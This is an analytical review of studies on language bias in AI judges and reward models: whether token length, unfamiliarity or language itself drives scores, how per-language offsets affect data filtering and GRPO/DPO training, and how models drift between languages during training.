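Chinese usually needs fewer characters than English for the same content, so if the judges in Judge-LS reacted to the number of characters, their preference for Chinese would be a preference for the shorter answer. Token counts depend on the tokenizer. In Serval's counts, Chinese took slightly fewer tokens than English with DeepSeek V4 but more with GPT-4o, so the Chinese answer is probably slightly shorter for one judge and may be longer for another. The same preference for Chinese could therefore count as a preference for shorter or longer answers,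 depending on the judge and the unit.

In *Fairness or Fluency?*, the English option will usually have fewer tokens than its competitor, and the gap is large for Hindi with the Llama 3 and Qwen3 tokenizers. A judge that favored high token counts would therefore lean towards Hindi, so a preference for English must have another cause, which could include a bias against long answers. Correct exam options may be longer than wrong ones, but that difference largely cancels in this comparison because each language supplies the correct option equally often.

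The best evidence about length comes from translating only the question from English into another language. The two answers don't change, so their lengths stay the same in any unit. If a judge then switches from favouring the English answer to favouring the other one, as M-Prometheus seems to, a fixed preference for longer or shorter answers can't have caused the switch. A length preference could still contribute to the part of a judge's preference that doesn't change with the question's language, such as Aya Expanse's lean towards English.

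The comparisons between languages in Judge-LS don't allow even that check. The comparisons within a language provide little evidence about length either, because the longer answer usually stays longer after translation. Yin flagged translations that were much shorter than the originals, but did not relate length to the verdicts.

Neither study varied length independently of language, which would require a short and a long version of each answer in both languages. *Fairness or Fluency?* does test another possible cause, a difference in how predictable the two options are to the judge, by comparing the judge's choices with the perplexity of each option.

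## Whether length, unfamiliar text or the language itself explains the differences

An AI judge might score a Hindi answer higher than its English original because the Hindi version takes more tokens, because Hindi text is less familiar to the judge, or because the judge grades Hindi more leniently. Two 2026 papers use statistics to separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of language. Neither treats length as a separate factor, and one measures unfamiliarity with what is almost a token count.

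### Two measures of surprise

For an answer to a question x with T tokens, t₁ to t_T, the summed surprise is

S = −Σ ln P(t_j | x and the tokens before t_j), added up over all T tokens,

and its per-token surprise is S / T. Perplexity is e^(S/T). A token with a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand adds 6.9. No token can lower the sum, so S grows as an answer gets longer.

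Researchers often use quantities like these to measure how unsure a model is. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared eight measures of uncertainty on four models and found that several rose or fell with the length of the answer. Dividing by the number of tokens doesn't reliably remove this effect. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) found that measures designed to correct for length still depended on it.

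Zhou and colleagues, who found higher scores in languages with less web text, used the sum, calculated with the base language model behind each of their four reward models. Since every language version has the same content, they interpret a higher sum as a sign that the language is harder for the model. They reject the average because an unfamiliar language raises both the total surprise and the number of tokens, so dividing one by the other cancels out the increases.

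### How well summed surprise predicts scores

Languages with a higher summed surprise tend to get higher scores. The rank correlation across the 23 languages is +0.81 for all four reward models combined, but it is weaker for each model separately.

| Reward model | Correlation across languages | Range over the four categories |
|---|---|---|
| BTRM-Qwen | +0.67 | −0.14 to +0.86 |
| Skywork-Llama | +0.52 | +0.36 to +0.58 |
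| Skywork-Gemma | +0.51 | −0.66 to +0.65 |
| URM-Llama | +0.35 | +0.12 to +0.50 |

The figure for URM-Llama could be due to chance. Reasoning questions fit the pattern worst, and for Skywork-Gemma they reverse it.

Zhou and colleagues also report a correlation of +0.50 between summed surprise and scores across individual answers from all models and categories. But within a single model and category, summed surprise explains at most 21.9% of the variance in scores (a correlation of 0.47), and the median is about 4%. Part of the +0.50 therefore probably comes from differences between models or categories.

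To test whether surprise accounts for the differences between languages, the researchers fitted three regressions:

1. score = a + b·S
2. score = a + language term
3. score = a + b·S + language term

The third regression fitted significantly better than the first in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and category. Averaged over the published results for all 16, language explains 4.4% of the variance on its own and adds 4.6% when the regression already includes summed surprise. On average, therefore, accounting for surprise doesn't reduce the language effect.

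This is weaker evidence against the uncertainty explanation than it seems. When every language has its own term, that term absorbs the effect of the language's average surprise, so the regression can estimate b only from differences between answers in the same language. A judge that was more lenient in unfamiliar languages would produce the same result. The test shows only that the slope estimated within languages doesn't account for the gaps between them.

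Those slopes are also inconsistent. Zhou and colleagues fitted 368 slopes, one for each combination of language, model and category. Of these, 143 were significantly positive, 66 were significantly negative, and 159 were not significant. For chat questions designed to mislead judges, all 23 slopes were positive for BTRM-Qwen and all 23 were negative for URM-Llama. They conclude that harder content doesn't reliably raise scores.

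Length could also explain the conflicting slopes. Within one language, a longer answer nearly always has a higher summed surprise, so a slope may mostly reflect how a reward model scores long answers. Fein and colleagues found that some reward models give long English answers higher scores and others give them lower scores.

### The token counts behind the sums

Zhou and colleagues published both measures for five languages, computed with the model behind URM-Llama. Dividing the sum by the per-token figure gives the approximate number of tokens in an average answer. The last column shows URM-Llama's standardized score, averaged over the four categories.

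| Language | Summed surprise | Per-token surprise | Implied tokens | Tokens relative to English | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 9,441 | 33.97 | 278 | 2.59 | +0.93 |
| Hindi | 7,018 | 33.45 | 210 | 1.95 | +0.25 |
| Arabic | 4,853 | 31.55 | 154 | 1.43 | +0.26 |
| Italian | 4,873 | 32.45 | 150 | 1.40 | −0.32 |
| English | 3,603 | 33.52 | 107 | 1.00 | −0.30 |

Summed surprise is 2.62 times as high in Hebrew as in English. Hebrew has 2.59 times as many tokens but only 1.01 times the surprise per token, so nearly all of the difference in summed surprise comes from the number of tokens.

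The implied counts are plausible. With Llama 3's tokenizer, Serval measured token premiums of 2.63 for Hindi news and 1.73 for Arabic, both higher than the ratios in the table. But the answers here include mathematics and code, which take about the same number of tokens in any language. If mathematics and code made up 41% of the English tokens, both premiums would fall to almost exactly the ratios in the table.

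Zhou and colleagues take the flat per-token figures as evidence that two effects cancel. The figures would look the same if the model assigned every token about the same probability and the sum just rose with the number of tokens. The +0.81 correlation could therefore largely reflect a link between scores and token counts, which would leave length bias as a possible cause. A regression with a separate term for the token count could help to distinguish the two explanations, but none of the three has one.

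Santilli and colleagues show that results can mislead when an uncertainty measure and the metric used to test it both depend on length. When they graded answers with simple text-matching metrics, token count predicted which answers were correct about as well as uncertainty measures did. When AI judges graded the answers, token count came last, because the judges' verdicts depended much less on length.

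The per-token figures also seem too high. Llama 3.1's tokenizer has about 128,000 entries, so a model that guessed uniformly among them would have a surprise of ln(128,000), or 11.8, per token. A figure of 33 means the model typically gave the actual next token a probability of about one in 200 trillion, which a working language model shouldn't do on ordinary answers. If the figures are all too high by the same factor, the correlations still hold. If the model wasn't working properly, for example because its output layer failed to load, the sums may reflect little more than the number of tokens.

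The sums for the model behind BTRM-Qwen are even higher, starting at 4,850 for English. Only Skywork-Gemma's are on a believable scale, at 559 for English, or about 5 per token if its English token count is similar. Its sums still correlate positively with scores overall, so the scale problem isn't enough to dismiss the association.

Token counts don't explain all of the scores either. Arabic and Italian answers have almost the same number of tokens and the same summed surprise, but URM-Llama scores Arabic 0.58 standard deviations higher. Italian answers take 40% more tokens than English ones but get almost the same score. Something else must differ between these languages, such as the judge's comprehension, the standard it applies or the quality of the translations.

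### Uncertainty without token probabilities

Other measures of uncertainty show a similar pattern, which is the best reply to the objection about token counts. Zhou and colleagues tested three measures that don't use token probabilities.

| Judge | Measure | Correlation with scores across languages | Correlation across answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| URM-Llama | Disagreement between five ratings | +0.73 | +0.92 |
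| URM-Llama | Predicted variance | +0.43 | +0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Semantic entropy | +0.68 | +0.19 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | Semantic entropy | +0.65 | +0.24 |

URM-Llama rates five attributes of an answer and combines the ratings into a score. The first measure is the spread of those same ratings, so it can rise with the score even when the judge is no less certain. For example, doubling ratings of 1, 2 and 3 doubles both their average, from 2 to 4, and their standard deviation, from 0.8 to 1.6. The spread and the score have a correlation of +0.92 across answers, which suggests that this scaling explains much of the variation in the spread.

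Semantic entropy is better evidence. Zhou and colleagues sampled five written judgments of each answer and had a program group those with the same meaning. The entropy is zero if all five fall into one group and 1.61 if each forms its own. Santilli and colleagues warn that semantic entropy can depend on length when researchers calculate it from the probabilities of whole texts, but Zhou and colleagues used only the sizes of the groups.

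The uncertainty measure could still depend on length indirectly, because a longer answer gives a judge more to comment on. The grouping program may also separate judgments that mean the same thing, probably more often in languages with less training text. These results make it unlikely that the link between uncertainty and scores is only an artefact of counting tokens. They don't show that uncertainty raises scores, because a language that makes a judge unsure also makes it more likely to overlook mistakes.

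### Flaws that the judge misses

Missed faults may be enough to explain the higher scores. Zhou and colleagues scored only rejected answers, most of which have some fault. A judge that reads Hindi less well will miss more of those faults and so give higher scores.

Son and colleagues found, as this would predict, that bad answers scored higher and good answers lower as the amount of web text fell. One judge that showed this narrowing, Skywork-Llama, also has the strongest language effect of the eight in Zhou and colleagues' study. The judges were also 18.4% less accurate on safety questions in languages with little text than in English. However, the test of good and bad answers used a single, easy task, and many of its 122 languages have far less text than any of the 23.

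Pairwise accuracy provides another check, because adding the same amount to every score in a language doesn't change it. If the judge missed flaws, accuracy would be lower in the languages where rejected answers score higher. In the average of the four reward models' published results on ordinary chat and safety questions, accuracy and rejected-answer scores have a rank correlation of −0.73. English has the highest accuracy (93.8%) and the lowest scores for rejected answers. Greek (82.9%) and Hebrew (79.5%) have the lowest accuracies and the highest scores for rejected answers.

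That correlation is about as strong as the one with summed surprise, and it fits a judge that misses flaws better than one that shifts all scores equally. But a judge could be both more lenient and less perceptive in languages it knows less well, so this isn't proof. Random errors in the scores of rejected answers would also push the correlation in this direction, since a rejected answer that scores too high is more likely to beat the preferred one.

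The spread of scores is also consistent with the judge missing more flaws in Hindi, Turkish and Persian than in English. After subtracting each language's average, the standard deviation of reward scores is 5.9 in English and 4.7 in the other three. A judge that notices fewer differences between answers would give them more similar scores.

Scores for the preferred answers would settle much of this:

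| Preferred answers in the higher-scoring languages | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Rise as much as the rejected answers | The judge is more lenient in those languages |
| Rise, but by less | Both leniency and missed flaws |
| Stay level or fall | The judge misses flaws, and perhaps strengths |

Reward models are better suited to this comparison than prompted judges, whose scores are capped at 5. The researchers must already have the scores, because they needed them to calculate pairwise accuracy.

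### Perplexity in direct comparisons

*Fairness or Fluency?* tests nearly the opposite idea, that judges prefer answers with low perplexity, meaning text that is more predictable to the model. If they do, a judge that favors English over Yoruba might only be favoring predictable text.

The researchers first removed questions that nobody could answer without seeing the options, such as "Which of the following is true?" Each judge then answered the remaining questions in its own words. GPT-4.1 rewrote the two exam options in the style of that answer, so that an unfamiliar style would not raise the options' perplexity. Finally, the researchers calculated perplexity only over the words that stated the answer.

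The study measured preference as the log-probability of choosing the first option minus that of choosing the second. Preference had a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in log perplexity, so judges leaned towards the more predictable option, but this accounts for only 9% to 16% of the variance. Some of the correlation may reflect knowledge rather than a bias towards predictable text, because a judge that has learned the correct answer will usually assign it lower perplexity than the wrong one.

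Adding language to the regression explained more of the variance, and the paper used an F-test to check that the improvement was larger than chance. The improvement was greatest for Yoruba and other languages with little text, and small for Chinese. The paper concludes that low perplexity alone can't explain the preference for English.

Measurement error weakens that conclusion, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose perplexity alone affects a judge's decisions, and half of the variation in measured perplexity within each language is noise. The estimated slope would then be half as steep as the true one. Perplexity would account for only half of the gap between English and Yoruba, and the regression would attribute the other half to language, even though language has no effect of its own.

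A second problem is that averaging perplexity over tokens makes finely split text look more familiar than it is, probably most of all in Yoruba. The language term would then include the effect of unfamiliarity that perplexity did not measure.

The two papers use opposite measures, each with a weakness that the other avoids. Their results also differ, with higher surprise going with higher scores in Zhou and colleagues' paper and with fewer wins in *Fairness or Fluency?*. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Zhou and colleagues had judges score flawed answers separately, while *Fairness or Fluency?* had them choose between a correct answer and a wrong one.

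### Translated text and faulty templates

Judges might also respond to signs of translation. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* tests this in 30 languages, ten at each of three levels of available text. A judge compared original texts with machine back-translations of them, in both orders. The two versions differed by at most 5% in token count, so length could hardly influence the choice. The paper measures bias as the share of consistent verdicts that favoured the back-translation.

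For GPT-4o, this share was low in languages with plenty of text and much higher in those with little. The paper calls this a preference for translated text, but a judge that picked at random would score 0.5. On a set of open-ended answers, a Qwen3 model averaged 0.09 in the high group, 0.11 in the middle group and 0.27 in the low group. Its highest share was 0.47, in Yoruba, so it still chose the human text more often than not in every language listed. Much of the rise could therefore come from the judge failing to tell the two versions apart.

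The judges did pick the translated version more often when its per-token surprise was lower than the original's. Because the token counts were almost equal, this is better evidence that predictability matters apart from length than either of the other two papers offers. It applies only to choices between texts in the same language.

In Zhou and colleagues' study, only the English answers were original, so a preference for translated text could make English look harshly scored. That preference probably can't explain the differences between the other languages. The Qwen3 model's figure was 0.089 for both Hindi and Portuguese, yet the four reward models scored Hindi an average of 0.40 standard deviations higher than Portuguese.

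Individual translations may affect scores more than a judge's average preference for one language over another. After Zhou and colleagues removed each language's average, 18.8% of the remaining variance in reward scores was specific to particular combinations of answer and language. Uneven translation would produce such variance, and so would a judge that catches a fault in one language but misses it in another.

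Son and colleagues warn that machine translation can add errors that make the original labels wrong. Translation also weakens their own safety questions, because Google Translate produced the unsafe answers while GPT-4o-mini wrote the safe ones directly in each language. A judge could therefore do better simply by preferring fluent text.

Faulty wording can also make a judge look biased when it isn't. Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, tested whether GPT-4o-mini penalizes hedged answers, such as "I think it is Canberra", in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. In a pilot, the model accepted 95% of correct answers when they were stated plainly but only 60% when they were hedged. After finding that some of their Hindi templates were unnatural or ambiguous, the researchers rewrote the templates and expanded the test from five questions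 to 320. The model then accepted 99.84% of the plain answers and 99.92% of the hedged ones.

The pilot had only 20 correct answers in each style, so the original gap was seven answers. The questions changed along with the templates, so the template repair may not explain all of the improvement. In pairwise judging, the judge still preferred plain answers, choosing them in 1,276 of 1,280 pairs where both answers were correct. But when the plain answer was wrong and the hedged one was correct, it chose the plain answer in only two of 1,280 pairs.

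Awkwardly translated instructions could also have shifted the scores from Zhou and colleagues' prompted judges, but not the scores from their reward models, which received no instructions. Awkwardly translated answers could have affected both sets of scores.

### An experiment that would isolate length

To separate language from token count, researchers need a concise and a wordy version of the same answer in each language. In this invented example, Hindi takes twice as many tokens as English, and two judges have different biases:

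| Version | Tokens | Judge that adds 0.3 per doubling of tokens | Judge that adds 0.3 to Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise English | 100 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Wordy English | 200 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Concise Hindi | 200 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Wordy Hindi | 400 | 3.6 | 3.3 |

Both judges score the concise Hindi version 0.3 higher than the concise English one, so researchers can't distinguish the judges by comparing only those versions. Including the wordy English version lets them do so, because it has as many tokens as the concise Hindi one.

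Content has to vary too. Each of the four versions should exist in a sound form and in a form with a known fault, such as a wrong figure or a missing step. Researchers could then fit

score = fault + a · log₂(tokens) + language + (fault × language).

The coefficient a measures the effect of length, and the language term measures leniency towards sound answers. The last term measures whether a fault lowers the score less in one language than in another, as would happen if the judge missed more faults in that language. Native speakers should write or correct all the versions and confirm that they still contain the faults. Translating an English version into another language and back, then scoring it again, would show how much translation itself changes the score.

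In this design, the token count still changes with the amount of visible text. With an open model, researchers could also separate these two, because a tokenizer's vocabulary usually allows several ways to split the same string. They could give the judge the same answer twice, once in its normal tokens and once in smaller ones. Unusual splits might make the judge less reliable, so this test should include English answers for comparison.

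The experiment wouldn't need to be large. If the difference between two versions of an answer has a standard deviation of one point, detecting an average difference of 0.2 points with 80% power takes about (2.8 / 0.2)² = 196 answers. Testing whether a fault lowers the score less in Hindi than in English takes about twice as many, because it compares two differences.

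## What happens when the judgments filter data and train models

Developers use judges' scores to choose training data and train models, so a judge that scores one language too high could change what a model learns. Whether this happens depends mainly on which scores the system compares.

### Where a constant offset cancels

Suppose a judge adds 0.5 to the score of every Hindi answer. A model writes three answers to one question, and they deserve scores of 3.4, 3.0 and 2.6. The table shows the judge's scores when all three answers are in English, when all three are in Hindi, and when only the 3.0 answer is in Hindi.

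| Languages of the answers | Scores | Above a cutoff of 3.2 | Top-scoring answer | Scores minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All English | 3.4, 3.0, 2.6 | 1 | Best | +0.40, 0.00, −0.40 |
| All Hindi | 3.9, 3.5, 3.1 | 2 | Best | +0.40, 0.00, −0.40 |
| English, Hindi, English | 3.4, 3.5, 2.6 | 2 | Middle | +0.23, +0.33, −0.57 |

The offset enters when the judge scores the answers, not when the model writes them, although the writing step determines whether the group mixes languages. A filter with a fixed cutoff does not reduce the offset, so the middle answer fails in English and passes in Hindi, whatever the other two answers are.

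Many developers instead build preference pairs, with the top-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. The offset cancels if all the answers are in Hindi, but in the mixed group it makes the middle answer outscore the best one. DPO uses only the label, so the size of the offset no longer matters, but the label is still wrong.

Group-relative training (GRPO) subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, which removes the language offset if the whole group is in one language but only part of it if the languages are mixed. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) also relies on this subtraction. It adds its length penalty to a constant, while most earlier methods subtract the penalty from one, and the effect is comparable because only differences within the group matter.

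A difference in spread can remain even when an offset cancels. If a judge bunches its Hindi scores together, the differences within a Hindi group are smaller. Standard GRPO compensates by dividing by the group's standard deviation. *Magistral* describes a variant that divides by the standard deviation of a whole batch of questions, so a language with bunched scores would get a weaker training signal. Mistral's own rewards came from programs that check answers, which avoids the problem.

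### Acceptance rates under one cutoff

Zhou and colleagues measured how much acceptance rates differ between languages when the same cutoff applies to all of them. For each judge and category, they set the cutoff at the median score and calculated the share of answers in each language that scored above it. They used the same rejected answers as in their other tests, so a higher acceptance rate means that more of the worse answers get through.

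The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest acceptance rates across languages for each of the four reward models. The last column shows the gap after correcting for each language's average score.

| Category | Gap | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 33.8 | 13.5 |
| Misleading chat | 43.0 | 13.0 |
| Reasoning | 20.1 | 7.5 |
| Safety | 36.9 | 12.2 |
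| Average | 33.4 | 11.6 |

The largest gap the paper reports is 43 points, but each row appears to average the four models, so a single model can exceed it. Skywork-Llama accepted 23% of the English safety answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones, a gap of 44 points. Its pairwise accuracy was 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian, so a pairwise test would have shown little sign of this gap.

The two newer prompted judges also had gaps. GPT-4.1-mini's were 19.6 points on safety and 14.0 on misleading chat, and Qwen3-32B's were 32.7 and 29.7.

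Some gap would appear by chance, because the highest and lowest of 23 measured rates always differ. Suppose every language had a true acceptance rate of 50%. With 100 unrelated answers per language, each measured rate would have a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 5 percentage points.

The highest of 23 such rates exceeds the lowest by an average of about 3.9 standard deviations, or 19 points. But the languages share the same 100 answers, so an unusually good set raises all the rates together. About 81% of the variance within languages is shared by all translations of an answer. If the scores are roughly normal, this lowers the relevant standard deviation to about 3.1 points and the expected gap to about 12 points.

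The average gap of 33.4 points is far above either figure. GPT-4.1-mini's gap of 14.0 points is not far above them, though the estimate is rougher for a judge that gives only whole numbers. The English-Ukrainian pair was chosen as an example because its gap was large, so the true gap is probably somewhat below 44 points.

The gap in acceptance rates also depends on the cutoff. Suppose one language's scores average half a standard deviation higher than another's. A cutoff at the lower-scoring language's average accepts 50% of its answers and 69% of the other's. A cutoff two standard deviations above that average accepts 2.3% and 6.7%. The gap shrinks from 19 percentage points to 4, but the higher-scoring language's acceptance rate is now nearly three times the other's.

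### Who bears the cost

A safety filter's high acceptance rate for a language mostly harms the people who use that language. If Skywork-Llama's scores decided which answers to show, Ukrainian speakers would see more of the answers that the filter should stop. People who never use Ukrainian could also be affected, because harmful text is easy to translate.

When the filter selects training data, its mistakes harm the next model. A developer who started with equal numbers of these rejected safety answers in each language would keep about 2.9 Ukrainian ones for every English one. The next model would then learn from more Ukrainian text, but a larger share of it would be poor. The accepted Ukrainian answers include the one that agrees that free speech leads to hate speech.

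The same cutoff could hurt English speakers by discarding good English answers. This would happen if the preferred answers also score lower in English, which is still unknown. Some of the rejected answers are harmless.

### An earlier case with German tweets

If a high score leads to removal, the harm falls on the people who write in the language. The Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that readers will find a comment toxic. It is a classifier and doesn't judge answers to questions, but websites apply cutoffs to its scores in the same way. Reddit and *The New York Times* have used it.

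*Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions for toxicity. The median German score was 0.085 higher than that of its translation. For Italian tweets, the difference was close to zero.

The study then simulated removing every tweet that scored above a cutoff. Across the range of cutoffs, the German scores led to a median of 430% more removals than the English ones. At 0.7, the cutoff Perspective recommended, the paper reports a tenfold difference. Differences this large don't require a large shift in the average score, because few tweets score near the cutoff in either language. The study did not count tweets that a platform actually removed.

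Translation could have softened insults in the German tweets. To check this, the researchers translated Italian tweets into both German and English, and got similar results. German Wikipedia summaries also scored higher than English ones, although an encyclopedia should contain little abuse in either language.

German has plenty of text, so this case doesn't fit the idea that judges misjudge languages with little text. More than 10% of the German scores also clustered at a few exact values. The researchers found no such clusters in other languages and could not trace the German ones to particular words or letters. They suspect a fault in the model, but its internal workings are not public.

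The scores date from 2022 and 2023, and the model may have changed since. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close on December 31, 2026, after which nobody will be able to repeat the test.

### Correcting each language separately

The simplest correction subtracts each language's offset from its scores:

offset = average score in the language − average score over all languages.

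Subtracting the offset from a language's scores and keeping one cutoff for all languages has the same effect as raising that language's cutoff by the offset. Zhou and colleagues found that this correction lowered the average acceptance gap from 33.4 to 11.6 points.

They also report that the correction removed 100% of the variation in average scores between languages. This had to happen, because subtracting each language's deviation from the overall average makes all the averages equal. The drop in the acceptance gap is a real result, but it would probably be smaller on new answers, because the researchers calculated the offsets from the same answers they tested them on.

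The paper attributes the remaining 11.6-point gap to differences that a single offset can't capture, but chance could account for most of that gap. Fitting offsets to the test answers also removes some of the sampling noise. Adjusting the earlier estimate for this gives an expected gap of about 10 points even if the languages no longer differ.

Some real differences remain after the correction, and a median cutoff may hide them. The standard deviation is 5.9 for English scores and 4.7 for Hindi scores. If both are roughly normal, a cutoff at the average accepts half of each. A cutoff six points higher would accept about 16% of the English answers and 10% of the Hindi ones, so Hindi would still be at a disadvantage.

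Developers also need to calculate offsets from parallel content. If they used ordinary answers instead, and the model's Hindi answers really were worse than its English ones, making the averages equal would hide the difference in quality.

Even with parallel content, an offset estimated only from bad answers can be wrong for good ones. Suppose a judge scores bad Hindi answers 0.5 too high because it misses their faults, but scores good ones correctly. Subtracting 0.5 from every Hindi score would correct the bad answers but leave the good ones 0.5 too low. A developer should therefore estimate the offset separately for good and bad answers, and use a single correction only if the two estimates agree.

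Any correction by language depends on identifying the language correctly, which fails on text that mixes languages.

### Models that switch to English

Zhou and colleagues predict that a model trained on such scores may learn to raise its reward by changing language. That is plausible, since the Hindi answer in the example's mixed group gets too much reward, but they did not train any models to test it. Other researchers have observed models switching language during training, but those models moved towards English, which most of the judges Zhou and colleagues tested score comparatively low. The reward in those experiments also did not come from a judge.

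*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes GRPO training on school arithmetic problems translated into five languages. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. The researchers then measured accuracy on test problems in the training language, and the share of words in the model's working that were in that language.

| Model | Training language | Words in that language, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
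|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | Ukrainian | 82.9% → 0.3% | 53.8% → 70.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Thai | 94.2% → 84.1% | 58.3% → 74.6% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Japanese | 97.0% → 96.4% | 56.0% → 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ukrainian | 98.8% → 99.3% | 34.8% → 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Thai | 87.2% → 8.3% | 36.6% → 68.3% |
| OLMo 2 1B | Japanese | 86.2% → 2.3% | 7.2% → 52.6% |

The switch to English arises within groups of attempts that mix languages. The model occasionally writes its working in English, and those attempts are correct more often, so training makes English more likely in the next round. For Llama in Ukrainian, nearly all of the change happened between training steps 100 and 250, as accuracy jumped. When the researchers sampled less varied answers, 82% of the words stayed Ukrainian, but accuracy reached only 64.2%.

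The paper concludes that the drift is worst for languages with less training text. The results support this only in part, because Llama switched away from Ukrainian but not Thai, while Qwen did the opposite. OLMo 2, trained mostly on English, switched away from all five languages. Switching does not account for all of the gains, since Llama improved by 16 points in Thai while still writing mostly in Thai.

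Training on harder problems can make a model switch languages. Qwen wrote 94% of its words in Korean after training on the arithmetic problems alone, but only 14.5% when the researchers added more difficult ones. Its accuracy on harder test problems rose from 27.1% to 46.7%.

The gain in accuracy is enough to explain the switch. Token counts may also favor English when there is a length penalty or a cutoff, but this experiment doesn't test that.

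### Rewards for staying in the user's language

Developers can counter the switch in language by rewarding answers in the language of the question. *Magistral* gives such answers a bonus of 0.1. A program strips out formulas and code, and then a small classifier checks the language.

This bonus is a constant, so it cancels whenever every response in a group earns it. It affects training only while some responses are in the wrong language, and its size then matters because it competes with the reward for being correct. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) gives the reward weights for CURE-Med, a system for medical questions in 13 languages that checks the language of the final answer. The table compares two kinds of response, assuming both have the right format.

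| System | Correct, wrong language | Incorrect, right language |
|---|---|---|
| Magistral | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| CURE-Med | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Huang and colleagues | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row comes from *Beyond English-Centric Training* by Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), who gave half the reward for a correct answer and half for the right language. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems in German without a language reward, and the model never kept its working in German on German test problems. With the language reward and an instruction to use German, it did so 99.9% of the time, but its average accuracy over six languages fell from 61.4% to 52.0%.

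The equal weights may explain part of that loss. Early in training, a wrong answer in German received as much reward as a correct one in English, so training did little to favor the correct one. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* also found that a language reward kept Llama's reasoning in Ukrainian, but accuracy improved less.

*Magistral* reports that its smaller bonus kept the model in the user's language while maintaining performance, even in languages outside the six it trained on. It gives no accuracy figures for a matching run without the bonus. The model scored lower on translated competition problems than on the English versions (63.7% in Chinese, for example, against 73.6% in English). The paper suggests that making the model reason in each language may have contributed to this gap, though the starting model had similar gaps.

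A bonus of 0.1 is not always enough. In the earlier example with a penalty for every token, the best English answer scored 0.14 more than the best answer in a language that needs twice as many tokens, so training on a group with both answers would still favour English after adding the bonus. *Think Natively* (2025) describes a much stronger rule, which subtracts 1 if either the working or the answer is in the wrong language.

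Getting a model to respond in the right language usually lowers its accuracy, but this loss may be partly avoidable. In *LANG* (2026), a prompting method raised the share of Qwen2.5-3B's responses in the right language from 23.3% to 85.1% but lowered accuracy by 11.3%. The paper's own method gives the model hints in the question's language during training. Across four models, it improved a combined measure of correctness and language by 24.1% on one benchmark, compared with GRPO and an ordinary language reward.

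### Training on answers in several languages

Some newer methods mix languages within a group of responses, so that a model can learn from whichever language produces the best answer. An offset would not cancel in such groups. *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (2026) scores each response by its similarity to a reference answer, which may be in another language. These raw scores are not comparable across languages, so they can favour the wrong response. The method estimates the typical scores for each pair of languages in advance and adjusts the rewards towards a common average. It also rewards language consistency separately.

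*CroCo* (2026) tests another problem with mixed pairs, using DPO on the model's own answers. Results were best when the question was in the same language as the preferred answer. When the question was in the rejected answer's language, performance fell in six of seven languages, by up to 4.7 points in French. The language of the question can therefore affect what a model learns from a pair, even if the judge picked the right winner.

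Training can also differ between languages when both answers in each pair are in the same language. *CAPO* (2025) reports that DPO rewards are distributed differently in Italian and German, and that the rejected answer still has the higher reward in many pairs in both languages after training. The paper attributes this partly to differences in tokenization and rescales the loss for each pair. The model's proficiency also differs between Italian and German, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of token counts.

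Testing the prediction by Zhou and colleagues would take two training runs on the same mixed-language groups, one with a reward model's raw scores and one with the offsets removed. If only the first model drifted towards the languages the reward model overrates, the offset would be the likely cause. Neither run should include a language bonus, which could hide the drift. Answer length and human ratings should be recorded in each language.
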